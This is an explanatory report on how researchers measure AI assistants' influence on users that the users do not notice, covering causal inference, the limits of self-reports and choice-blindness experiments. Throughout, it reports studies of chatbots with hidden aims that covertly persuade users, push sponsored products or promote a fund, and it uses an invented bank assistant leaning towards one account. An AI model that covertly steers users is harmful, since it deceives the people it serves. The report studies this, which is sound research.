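# Measuring conversational influence that users cannot detect in themselves

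## What counts as influence, and what a person may fail to notice

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about money, health, politics and their private lives, and the answers can change what they think or do. Often the person knows this, as when she asks which phone to buy and follows the advice. Sometimes the influence is undetected, meaning that a conversation changes her attitude or behaviour and she either fails to notice the change or fails to trace it to the conversation.

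Asking people whether a chat influenced them is a poor test, because those who did not notice the influence cannot report it. A researcher has to show separately that the conversation changed something and that the person was unaware of it. Both problems, the first statistical and the second psychological, predate chatbots.

### Influence as a difference between two outcomes

Suppose Ana asks her bank's assistant where to put her savings. A fixed-term account pays more interest but locks the money away for two years, while an easy-access account pays less but lets her withdraw whenever she wants. The bank has set the assistant to favour the fixed-term account. In this report, such a preference is called a lean, whether someone chose it or the assistant has it by default. The lean's influence on Ana is the difference between what she thinks or does after this conversation and what she would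 have thought or done after the same conversation without the lean.

The statistician Paul Holland set out the general form of this idea in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), and credited it to Donald Rubin. He wrote Y(u, t) for the response of person u after a treatment t, and Y(u, c) for the same person's response after a control condition c. The treatment's effect on that person is Y(u, t) − Y(u, c). Nobody can observe both quantities for one person, which Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Letting Ana talk to both versions of the assistant in turn does not solve this problem, because she would start the second conversation having already had the first.

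Influence in this sense differs from change over time. Ana might have come to like the fixed-term account even without the chat, after reading about falling interest rates. The chat might also influence her by keeping her in a view she would otherwise have dropped, and her ratings before and after would then match.

The size of an effect also depends on what it is compared with. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When an assistant actively pushed the sponsored titles, 61.2% of people chose one. The share was 22.4% with an ordinary search page that ranked those titles near the top, and 26.8% with an assistant that only listed them first. The effect of the pushing is therefore 38.8 percentage points compared with the search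 page and 34.4 compared with the milder assistant.

The table below gives four invented savers, each of whom rates the fixed-term account from 0 (certainly not) to 100 (certainly).

| Saver | Rating after the leaning assistant | Rating after an even-handed assistant | Effect of the lean | What a researcher records in one draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 50 | +20 | 50 (even-handed) |
| Ben | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 (even-handed) |
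| Chloe | 85 | 55 | +30 | 85 (leaning) |
| Dev | 45 | 55 | −10 | 45 (leaning) |
| Average | 60 | 50 | +10 | 65 against 45 |

A researcher sees only one of each saver's two ratings. In the draw shown, random assignment put Chloe and Dev with the leaning assistant, and the difference between the groups is 20 points, twice the true average. The six possible ways to split four people into two pairs give differences of −10, 0, +10, +10, +20 and +30, which average +10. A single draw can therefore be wrong, but random assignment doesn't push the results consistently in one direction, and with hundreds of people in each group the possible results cluster closely around the true average. Researchers call the average difference the treatment effect, and the group used to estimate what would have happened without the influence the control arm.

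Without random assignment, differences that existed before the chat can be mistaken for influence. Suppose the savers pick their own assistants, and Chloe and Dev, who would rate the fixed-term account at 55 after an even-handed chat, pick the bank's. The comparison again gives 20 points, but only ten come from the assistant's lean. The other ten arise because Chloe and Dev already liked the account more than Ana and Ben did. Recruiting thousands more savers who choose in the same way would make the estimate more precise without removing this error.

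The true average of +10 describes none of the four. Ben did not move, and Dev moved in the opposite direction, perhaps because a sales pitch put him off. Holland warned that where effects vary widely between people, the average may be irrelevant to a particular person. An experiment can show that an assistant moved a group on average without showing that it moved any particular member, so its result doesn't justify telling Ana that the assistant changed her mind.

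### The size of an effect, and how sure to be of it

Real experiments have the same scatter as the six draws, on a smaller scale. Researchers usually report it as a 95% confidence interval, a range around the estimate calculated so that, if they repeated the study many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true average effect. The 95% describes the method over many repetitions, so it implies less about any single range than people tend to think. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found that a high proportion of readers overstate how certain it is that a given interval contains the true value.

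Researchers can express the size of an effect in several units, and one experiment gives the same results in three of them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, for eight weeks. Another group instead had one openly persuasive chat on the subject. The open chat moved answers by 0.49 points on a five-point scale. How large that is depends on how much people's answers already differ, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. The SD is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. It was about 1.4 points in this study, so the open chat's effect was 0.36 SD. The covert chatbot's effect was 0.05 points, or 0.034 SD. Dividing by the SD lets researchers compare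 a study that uses a five-point scale with one that uses a slider from 0 to 100.

For yes-or-no outcomes, it is easier to picture an effect in percentage points, which are the difference between two percentages. When Velez and colleagues counted only whether people supported a payment of $1,500 a month, the open chat moved 21 people in a hundred towards the side it argued, and the covert chatbot moved one. The rise from 22.4% to 61.2% in the e-book experiment is 38.8 percentage points. It is also accurate to say that the figure nearly tripled, but that makes the same rise sound larger.

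The interval for the open chat, 0.305 to 0.412 SD, is well above zero. The interval for the covert chatbot runs from zero to 0.069 SD, so the data fit anything from no effect to double the estimate. On the yes-or-no measure, the covert chatbot's interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, partly because reducing a scale to yes or no discards every change that doesn't cross the cutoff. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, but they don't show that there was none.

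### What a conversation can change

The assistant could affect Ana's attitude, her factual beliefs, her choice or her later behaviour. Her attitude is how favourably she regards tying her money up. A factual belief is something she takes to be true but could be wrong about, such as that easy-access accounts never keep pace with inflation. Her choice is the account she opens. Her later behaviour includes whether she leaves the money alone for two years, pays a penalty to get it out, or goes back to the same bank for a mortgage.

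These can change separately. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran a task at Google DeepMind that is close to Ana's situation. Participants divided an imaginary $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a stable fund and a risky one, then either talked to a model instructed to promote one fund or read cards that favoured one. They divided the money again, then decided whether to consult a professional adviser and whether to stake a small bonus on their plan. Participants who talked to the model were more likely to reverse their preference between the funds and to stake the bonus than those who read the cards, but there was no detectable difference in how many asked for the adviser. In a parallel task about food supplements, stated preferences differed between the groups, but neither behavioural measure did.

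Political persuasion shows a similar gap. The experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but across the outcomes tested they found no sign that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour. So Ana's rating of an account right after the chat is weak evidence of where her money will be in a year.

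### Three ways to miss it

Suppose the lean did influence Ana, so that she opened the fixed-term account when she would otherwise have opened the easy-access one. She can fail to notice this at three points.

Ana may not notice the lean. The assistant brings up the higher interest in every reply and the withdrawal penalty only once, and she takes this for balanced advice. (A lean can also be obvious, as in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok inserted claims about South Africa into chats about baseball.) To show that Ana missed the lean, a researcher needs the transcript, to prove it was there, and her judgment of how even-handed the assistant was. The researcher also needs judgments from people who used an assistant with no lean, since some customers suspect any bank.

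Asking people whether an assistant was helpful does not show whether they noticed its influence. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 86.8% of the people who discussed hypothetical purchases with an agent that had a hidden aim found it helpful. Sabour and colleagues take this as a sign that most were unaware of the aim. That does not necessarily follow, because a shopper can recognise a sales pitch and still find it useful.

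Or Ana may not notice that her view has changed. She begins the chat inclined towards easy access and ends it believing that she had always preferred the fixed term. A gap between her view as recorded before the chat and her later recollection of it shows that she lost track of a change. Showing that the assistant caused the change requires a control arm.

Lastly, Ana may notice the change but credit her own reasoning, saying that she thought it over and will not need the money for two years. This is a failure of attribution, and showing it takes the most evidence. An experiment has to show that the lean moves people in Ana's position, and Ana has to explain her choice when asked a question that does not mention the assistant. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that weaken belief in conspiracy theories, asked people whose belief had fallen what they found persuasive about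 the AI's comments. They overwhelmingly named its facts, evidence and logic, but the question had already presented the AI as the cause.

More open-ended questions bring out other reasons. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people explained decisions they had made after an AI agent tried to persuade them, and they cited personal or practical reasons more often than the agent. Some of them were probably right, since they would have made the same decision without it. A list of answers can at least separate people who miss a change in their views from those who notice it but credit themselves. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) offered “I did not change my mind” and “I thought about the topic more on my own” as separate options.

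People who are more likely to notice an assistant's bias can be less likely to say it influenced them, so a single question about awareness would not distinguish the two. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society while an assistant that favored one side suggested text. When the assistant supported their own view, 10% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, and 34% said it had affected their argument. When it contradicted their view, 30% noticed the imbalance, and only about 20% acknowledged an effect.

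Recognising an attempt to influence you is also different from resisting it. For this reason, *AI Watchdog* (2026), a test of tools that warn users about manipulative replies, recorded separately whether people recognised such a reply and whether they chose the option it favoured.

Nobody can observe what a single person would otherwise have done, so evidence of an effect and evidence of unawareness have to be combined at the group level. In the e-book experiment, the assistant that pushed sponsored titles raised the share of people choosing one by 38.8 percentage points over the search page, so at least 38.8% of its users chose a sponsored title because they had the assistant instead of the search page. Only 22.3% of its users reported any bias. Even if the assistant had changed the choice of every one of them, at least another 16.5%, about one user in six, chose a sponsored title because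 of it and reported no bias. This figure is subject to sampling error, and the data don't show which users these were.

### Influence that goes unnoticed may still be welcome

None of this settles whether the assistant wronged Ana. If it had quietly steered her away from a penalty she could not afford, it would have influenced her just as much, without her noticing, and left her better off. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had people bring everyday questions such as “Should I start investing?” to assistants with hidden aims, some of which served the system's owner and some the user's own wellbeing. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, lists help with quitting smoking among the possible uses of persuasive AI, alongside scams and recruitment into cults.

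A person's unawareness of influence does not prove that anyone hid it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) defines covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. But influence can go undetected without any such attempt. An assistant may favour fixed-term accounts only because its training text does. People also overlook influence that is in plain view. When Salvi and colleagues warned participants about promotion and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, and many could not say afterwards which titles the assistant had favoured.

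After the e-book experiment, the researchers told all participants what had happened and let them swap their book for a dollar. Among people whose assistant had pushed them, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, and most of those who had first decided to keep theirs still did. That suggests little resentment, though people may have had little reason for it with only a dollar at stake.

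Some would object to the assistant steering Ana even if she later approved. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, and they count it as a harm in itself, whatever the outcome. On that view, whether the influence was acceptable depends on how it worked. Measuring the size of the effect can't show whether the assistant steered Ana or simply taught her something true about savings accounts.

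## What people can report about their own changes of mind

To find out whether the bank's assistant influenced Ana, a researcher could ask her why she chose the fixed-term account, what she thought of it last week, or whether the chat changed her mind. She would probably answer each question without hesitation. Since the 1970s, psychologists have compared such answers with experimental results and found errors that vary a good deal with the question.

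### Explaining a choice

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the best-known case against trusting people's explanations of themselves. In one study, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 12% chose the pair on the far left, 17% and 31% the two in the middle, and 40% the pair on the far right. (The percentages are from Wilson and Nisbett's fuller 1978 account, as quoted by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*.) When interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

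Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly lead someone to make it, not by remembering how they made it. People who prefer a pair of stockings mention its fine weave rather than its place on the table, because only the weave seems a plausible reason. These explanations are often correct, because the plausible cause is often the real one. But a stranger who had only heard about the situation could have given the same explanation.

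Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested that implication. Women read a long application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant and then said how each fact had affected their ratings. The researchers measured each fact's real effect by comparing the ratings of readers who had been given it with those of readers who had not. Other people guessed what effect such facts would have without seeing an application.

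For ratings of intelligence, readers' reports matched the real effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of .94 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). The outsiders did just as well, at .98. The readers' correlations were much lower for how much they liked the applicant (−.31), how sympathetic she seemed (.14) and how flexible she seemed (.11). The outsiders again gave much the same answers as the readers, and were wrong in the same way. Most people know that grades bear on intelligence, but few know that we tend to rate someone more favourably when we expect to meet them.

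People also report influences that did not occur. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 152 students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, but some read a version without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. So even if Ana says the assistant influenced her, it may not have.

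In one study, people both under-reported and over-reported an influence on their answers. Students memorised word pairs such as “ocean-moon”, then named examples from categories such as detergents. The pairs raised the average share giving the intended answer (Tide, for detergents) from 10% to 20%. For each of the eight target words, the researchers divided the number of people who reported an influence by the number whom the pairs had probably influenced. The ratios ranged from zero, where nobody reported an influence, to 244%, where reports outnumbered the likely cases by more than two to one.

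### What the critics dispute

Nisbett and Wilson said they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies cannot show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. In 2002, Wilson conceded that their 1977 claims had gone too far.

The stocking study has a more basic weakness, which is that position may not have affected people's choices at all, in which case those who denied its influence were right. With 52 people, a split at least that uneven would turn up about once in seventy tries even if position made no difference. That is reasonable evidence of an effect, but later results have been inconsistent. Nakajima and colleagues found that people in a Japanese cafeteria took more chopsticks from the right-hand bin than from the middle or left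 one, and that supermarket shoppers also favoured the right. An earlier supermarket study in California had found that shoppers favoured the middle. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues retested the preference for the rightmost item in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, with what Nakajima and colleagues call mixed results.

Even if position did affect which stockings people chose, their denials might still have been accurate. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued this in 1978, and Newell and Shanks (2014) have developed the argument in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. People inspected the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. Suppose they preferred the current pair as long as it was no worse than the last. With identical pairs, they would end up choosing the one on the far right. They would have compared quality at every step, so "quality" would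 be a true account of their decision, and position would matter only because it set the order. Newell and Shanks compare such a shopper to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that sceptics test whether people know what caused a mental process and then draw conclusions about whether they can observe the process itself.

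This is a good objection to the claim that people lack insight into their own reasoning, but it does much less to support self-reports as a test for influence. Ana weighs what the leaning assistant has told her, chooses the fixed term, and says she did so for the interest. Her explanation is true, but the lean still influenced her, because a different selection of facts would have led her to the other account. She can be fully conscious of her own reasoning and still not know that the assistant slanted the selection of facts she was reasoning about.

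Other critics objected to how Nisbett and Wilson collected and analysed their reports. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that the findings do not hold up after accounting for demand effects, which are changes in people's answers caused by their guesses about what the researcher expects. Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged that a shopper, asked by a stranger about the position of some stockings, may say no because yes would sound foolish. Smith and Miller reanalysed the job-application data and found clear evidence that readers had access to their own reasoning. Each of the original correlations compares group averages for five facts, so it rests on only five data points. In later experiments cited by Newell and Shanks, people's reports about themselves predicted their responses better than outsiders could.

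### Asking while the decision is under way

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished between the thoughts people report while working on a problem and the explanations they give later, which helps to explain these conflicting results. People can say their current thoughts aloud, but if a researcher later asks why they did something, they may have to reconstruct the answer and may fill it in with a plausible theory. Newell and Shanks apply this point in their criteria for a fair test of awareness. The question should concern what the person actually used to decide, come during the decision or straight after it, and offer the same cues the person had at the time. The answer should also be free of outside pressures, such as the wish to look sensible.

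Studies that do poorly on these criteria tend to find poor insight. Thirteen professional stockbrokers, for instance, judged a long series of stocks and afterwards estimated how much weight they had given each piece of information. Their estimates correlated at only .34 with the weights researchers calculated from their choices. In 2006 David Lagnado and colleagues instead had people rate how much they had relied on each cue every time they made a prediction. These ratings tracked the calculated weights closely, and giving them did not affect the accuracy of the predictions.

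Recognition tests also reveal knowledge that people don't volunteer. Newell and Shanks describe a study in which doctors each decided whether to prescribe for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at twelve bar charts, one of which showed the weights implied by their own decisions, and picked the three that seemed closest. Their picks included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Adam Morris and colleagues, in *Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes* (2023), found that people can report some of the weights behind their choices.

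Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influence on decisions in the areas they reviewed. In a published reply, Sher and Winkielman (2014) accepted that such evidence is only as good as the measure of awareness, but thought the review understated the evidence. The more relevant limit for conversations with an assistant is that these studies mostly gave people a fixed list of cues. The doctors knew they had a patient's age and cholesterol level to consider. Ana could perhaps report accurately that she gave the interest rate twice the weight of the penalty, but she could not report a weight for something the assistant never told her, or say how she would have weighed the penalty if it had come up as often as the interest rate.

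### Remembering an earlier view

Researchers can check a reported change of mind more easily than a reported reason, because they can record what someone thinks beforehand. Three studies did this and later asked people to recall their earlier views.

Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell (1970) used a standard method for changing attitudes: people write an essay against their own position, believing they have freely agreed to do so. As Nisbett and Wilson recount, the writers' attitudes moved substantially towards what they had written. Bem and McConnell then asked participants what their attitudes had been a week earlier. A control group remembered accurately, but the people who had changed reported that their earlier attitudes were the same as their current ones.

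George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973) used a discussion, so their experiment is closer to a persuasive chat. They asked high-school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children to integrate schools. One to two weeks later they brought together groups of three who agreed about busing, and added a fourth student who was secretly working for the researchers and had prepared arguments for the other side. The students who had opposed busing became much less opposed, and most of those who had favoured it came to oppose it.

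Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original answers, and reminded them that the researchers had those answers and would check. Students in a control group recalled theirs accurately. Among the students who had joined the discussion, those who had favoured busing remembered having opposed it, on average. They remembered being more opposed than the original opponents remembered being. No student said that the discussion had changed their position, though many said that it had broadened their awareness of the issues or supported what they already thought.

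In *Poor Metacognitive Awareness of Belief Change* (2018), Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams found a similar pattern without group pressure. Their participants stated how effective they thought spanking was as discipline, and later read a one-sided text about it. Afterwards, they tended to remember their earlier belief as closer to their current one than it had been.

The most likely explanation for these results is that people who can't recall an old opinion infer it from their current one. This works if their opinion hasn't changed, but it becomes less accurate the more a conversation changes it. Ordinary forgetting does not explain the results, since the control groups in the two older studies remembered well. A wish to appear consistent might explain part of them, but the students in the busing study knew that the researchers could tell if they misreported their old opinions.

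A researcher should therefore never use a remembered opinion as the baseline, but comparing it with a recorded one shows how much of a change the person has missed. If Ana rated the fixed-term account at 45 last week, rates it at 70 today and recalls having given it 65, she has missed 20 points of a 25-point change. Only a control arm can show whether the chat caused the change.

### “Did this change your mind?”

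Pollsters often ask people directly whether something changed their view, without measuring that view beforehand. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, report nearly 200 such questions from American polls in 2017 and 2018. In one poll, 29% of Alabama voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more likely to support him. Graham and Coppock think these voters were mostly saying that they supported him anyway. Psychologists call it response substitution when people answer the question they would like to answer instead of the one they were asked. Likewise, a saver who says that a chat made her more favourable to the fixed-term account might mean only that she likes it.

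Graham and Coppock propose a "counterfactual format", in which people answer two questions about their level of support rather than reporting how much it changed. They say how much they support something now, and how they would have answered had they not known a particular piece of information. Subtracting the second answer from the first gives their estimate of the information's effect.

The test required information that participants were unlikely to have seen before. One item concerned Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. One randomly assigned group read about Cornish and the accusation, then said whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him. In another group, a random half read about the accusation and the rest read a version without it. Everyone in that group rated their support for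 Cornish on a seven-point scale, then guessed how they would have answered after reading the other version. The benchmark was the difference between the two halves' first ratings, which is an ordinary experimental result.

| Effect of the accusation on support for Cornish | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Said it made them less likely to support him | 87% | 24% |
| Said it made no difference | 11% | 57% |
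| Said it made them more likely to support him | 2% | 19% |
| Estimate from the counterfactual format | −0.49 points | −1.07 points |
| Experimental benchmark | +0.02 points | −2.01 points |

Judging by the direct answers, the accusation reduced Democrats' support for Cornish and left most Republicans' views unchanged. In the experiment, support hardly changed among Democrats and fell by two points among Republicans. The counterfactual format correctly showed a larger loss among Republicans than among Democrats, but it underestimated the Republican loss by half and showed a loss among Democrats that the experiment did not find.

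Graham and Coppock ran the comparison for ten pieces of information in each party. The direct question gave the wrong direction in 12 of 20 cases, no better than chance. The counterfactual format did so in three. They wrote that in all three neither estimate was distinguishable from zero, but *Errata*, a later list of corrections, reduces this to two. The exception is the Cornish result among Democrats, where the guesses imply a clear loss of support.

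The score of three in twenty makes the counterfactual format look better than it is, because the estimate and the benchmark share data. Let A₁ and A₀ be the average first ratings of the people who did and did not read the information. Let G₁ be the average guess, by those who had not read it, of what they would have said if they had, and let G₀ be the opposite guess by those who had read it. The benchmark is A₁ − A₀. The counterfactual estimate is the average of A₁ − G₀ and G₁ − A₀, which for groups of equal size can be rearranged as

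½(A₁ − A₀) + ½(G₁ − G₀).

The benchmark makes up half of the estimate, so the two would tend to agree even if the guesses were poor. When a researcher questions only people who have already talked to an assistant, there is no A₀, so the estimate is A₁ − G₀ and its accuracy depends on the guess.

The guesses were often good, but not reliably. Graham and Coppock compared them with the other half's actual answers, and in 12 of 40 comparisons the difference was too large to attribute to chance. Eight of the ten topics came from a survey of only 417 people, so the test probably missed some moderate errors. Graham and Coppock describe the format as a measure of what people believe about an effect, but still recommend that pollsters drop the direct question.

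The counterfactual wording usually produces smaller reported changes. In an example from SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change*, when asked directly, 39% said they had become more concerned after a new COVID variant emerged, compared with 17% under the counterfactual wording. The drop alone doesn't show that the counterfactual wording is more accurate, though SurveyMonkey takes it as a sign of that. A question that led everyone to answer “no change” would produce an even larger drop. The support for the counterfactual wording comes from the comparisons with experiments.

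When an assistant leans toward one side, the lean's effect is the difference between that chat and an even-handed one. Ana can try to imagine that she never had the chat, but that is a different comparison. If she didn't notice the lean, she thinks her chat was even-handed. Asking her to imagine a fairer assistant would tell her that hers was unfair, and her answer would then partly reflect her opinion of banks.

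### Seeing the influence on other people

Many people accept that an influence is real but deny that it affected them. In an experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, volunteers took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some first swallowed a dummy pill that they were told would make their hearts race and their hands shake. They could blame the pill for these symptoms, and they accepted four times as much current as people who could blame only the shocks. When the experimenter asked one of them why he had taken so much, he suggested that building radios as a boy had got him used to it. Only three of twelve said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. Nisbett and Wilson report that, after hearing the full explanation, participants typically said that many people probably did react that way, but that as far as they could tell they had not.

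Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this pattern the bias blind spot in 2002. Irene Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) later asked more than 600 Americans how biased they were compared with the average American. Over 85% said they were less biased, and one person said more biased. Most people can be less biased than average if a few are far more biased, but those few should have turned up in the sample. The tendency was unrelated to how well people made decisions, so researchers can't avoid it by recruiting good decision-makers.

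Pronin and Matthew Kugler traced the blind spot to what Pronin calls the introspection illusion. People judge whether others are biased by how those others behave. When they judge themselves, they search their own thoughts for a biased motive, find none, and take that as evidence that they are unbiased. Pronin and Kugler recorded people thinking aloud about whether bias had affected their answers, and played the recordings to observers. The speakers concluded that they were probably unbiased, but the recordings did not convince the observers.

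Media researchers have similarly found that people expect a message to influence others more than themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect in 1983. In a study of an assistant, more users will probably say yes to "Would this chat sway most people?" than to "Did it sway you?" For a random sample of users, the average effect on "me" and the average effect on "people like me" are the same quantity, so if the two sets of answers differ, at least one set is wrong. The difference doesn't show which, because people may underrate the effect on themselves, overrate it on everyone else, or both.

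### What to ask, and when

Self-reports are most useful when each question asks for something the person is in a position to know, and when it comes before any question that might give her the answer. For Ana, a researcher could use this sequence:

| When | Question | What the answer can support |
|---|---|---|
| Some days before the chat | How favourable are you to the fixed-term account, from 0 to 100? | A record of her earlier view |
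| During the chat, if at all | What are you thinking about now? | Which considerations are on her mind, though not why they are there |
| Straight after | The same rating again | How far her view has moved and, averaged over randomly assigned groups, what the lean did |
| Next | What led you to that rating? | Her reasons, and whether she mentions the assistant unprompted |
| Next | What rating did you give last time? We will compare your answer with our record. | Whether she has kept track of the change |
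| Next | How would you have rated the account today if you had not had the chat? | Her belief about the chat's effect |
| Last | Did the assistant favour one of the accounts? | Whether she noticed a lean, once compared with answers from people whose assistant had none |

The rating comes before the reasons because giving reasons can disturb it. In a study by Wilson and colleagues, some people wrote down why they liked or disliked a set of puzzles before rating them. Their ratings predicted how long they later played with each puzzle much less well than the ratings of people who had written nothing. Asking for the rating first also protects the later answers. In Graham and Coppock's surveys, the share of people who claimed any change was ten percentage points lower when they could first state their level of support. Questions that mention the assistant come last because Ana can't bring it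 up unprompted after hearing them.

Asking participants questions during the chat lets them report thoughts they would otherwise forget, but it may also make them more watchful than ordinary customers. A researcher can check for this by questioning a random half of the participants and comparing how the lean affects each half.

Suppose Ana's rating rises from 45 to 70, but she remembers first saying 65 and attributes the change to the interest rate. The researcher can conclude that her view moved by 25 points and that she is aware of only five of them. Her reason may well be sincere and correct. If she also says the chat made no difference, that should be recorded as her opinion of the chat, not as evidence that the assistant had no effect.

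## Testing whether people recognise their own answers: choice blindness

Asking Ana what rating she gave last week requires her to remember it. A researcher can instead show her a wrong rating as if it were hers and see whether she objects. Suppose she rated the fixed-term account 45, but the screen shows 65 and she explains why she liked the account so much. Psychologists call this choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has altered a choice or answer presented as your own.

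The method has an advantage over the studies of Nisbett and Wilson, who had to infer people's errors by comparing groups. When someone explains an answer she never gave, the researcher knows that this particular person is not simply reporting how she reached it.

### The card trick

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) introduced the method with faces. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and participants pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid the pictures face down and slid one across the table. On some rounds, participants then explained their choice while looking at the picture. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card hidden behind the photograph to hand participants the face they had rejected.

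The researchers scored detection twice. During the task, they counted any sign that a participant thought something was wrong. Afterwards, they asked participants what they thought of the experiment and whether anything had seemed odd, then explained the trick and asked whether they had noticed anything like it. Anyone who said yes looked through the pictures and pointed out the ones they had suspected.

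The 118 people in the analysis caught 46 of 354 swaps (13%) immediately. Later claims brought the total to 26% at most, including claims from people who also picked out faces nobody had swapped. If the interview had stopped after asking whether anything seemed odd, it would have added only one detection. The detection rate therefore depends a good deal on how hard the researcher presses.

Independent raters found that people's explanations for swapped faces were as emotional, specific and confident as their explanations for faces they had actually chosen. Some explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had. Others fitted only the original choice, such as one that praised a smile when the woman in the picture looked solemn, so people had kept some memory of their first choice. Before explaining the trick, the researchers described an experiment with swapped faces to the people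 who had shown no sign of noticing. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed one.

### Altering opinions

Most people care little which of two strangers is more attractive, so later experiments altered answers about morals and politics. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, recruited 160 people in a park and had them rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). When participants turned back to the first page, a glued slip of paper had come off, revealing reversed versions of some statements next to their unchanged ratings. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden from mass surveillance of email now appeared to agree that such surveillance should be permitted. Participants read two reversed statements aloud and explained their position.

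Participants objected to 41% of the reversals on the spot, and their later claims to have noticed others raised the total to about 47%. (The paper's table gives 4.4% for the later claims, but its figures for the two halves of the sample imply about 6%.) Most participants (69%) accepted at least one reversal. For 53% of participants, all three raters, who did not know the original answers, agreed that the person had argued for the opposite view at least once.

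Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used a similar trick shortly before Sweden's 2010 election. Their 160 participants marked their voting intention on a 100 mm line between the left and right coalitions, then rated 12 policies that the coalitions disagreed on. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet favouring the other side and stuck it over the first. The other 47 discussed their real answers.

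People in the first group explained four altered answers each, on average, and corrected 22% of them. Because they corrected so few, 92% had a total score that favoured the other coalition, and all of them accepted it as their own. When the group marked their voting intention again, their marks had moved 15.9 mm towards the false score, while the control group's had moved 1.7 mm towards its true score.

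The paper also reports that 48% of the altered group were willing to consider switching coalition. That figure overstates the trick's effect, because it includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Ten per cent switched from one coalition to the other, and 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided.

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such shifts last in two experiments, with 140 and 232 people. Participants rated political statements on a tablet, then went over four of their answers with an experimenter. The tablet had moved two of the four across the midpoint of the scale. Participants could change any answer by pressing a button, and they corrected 48% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second.

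A few minutes later they rated the same statements on paper. On a 100-point scale, their views on the altered statements had moved 12 to 13 points further towards the false answers than their views on the unaltered ones. After a week the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. According to Strandberg and colleagues, an earlier study with faces, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), had found no effect after a week.

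The larger figures in the Swedish paper are less reliable. Views moved about 21 points further where people had accepted the false answer than where they had corrected it. But people were not randomly assigned to accept or correct answers, and they had been less confident about the answers they did not correct (56 out of 100, against 70, in the first experiment). The 12 to 13 points are the better estimate because the statements the tablet altered were chosen at random.

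The same problem affects the paper's finding about explaining answers. Half the participants had to explain their answers as well as confirm them. When they accepted a false answer, their views moved about ten points further than those of participants who only confirmed. But those who had to explain also corrected more of the false answers. Across all the altered statements, corrected or not, explaining added only about three points, which could be due to chance.

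### Why people stay silent

People who let a false answer pass may have noticed and kept quiet. In the study of moral statements, Hall and colleagues tried to make objecting easy by promising not to judge anyone's views. With the survey form they used, people who objected could also easily excuse the mismatch by saying they had misread a statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

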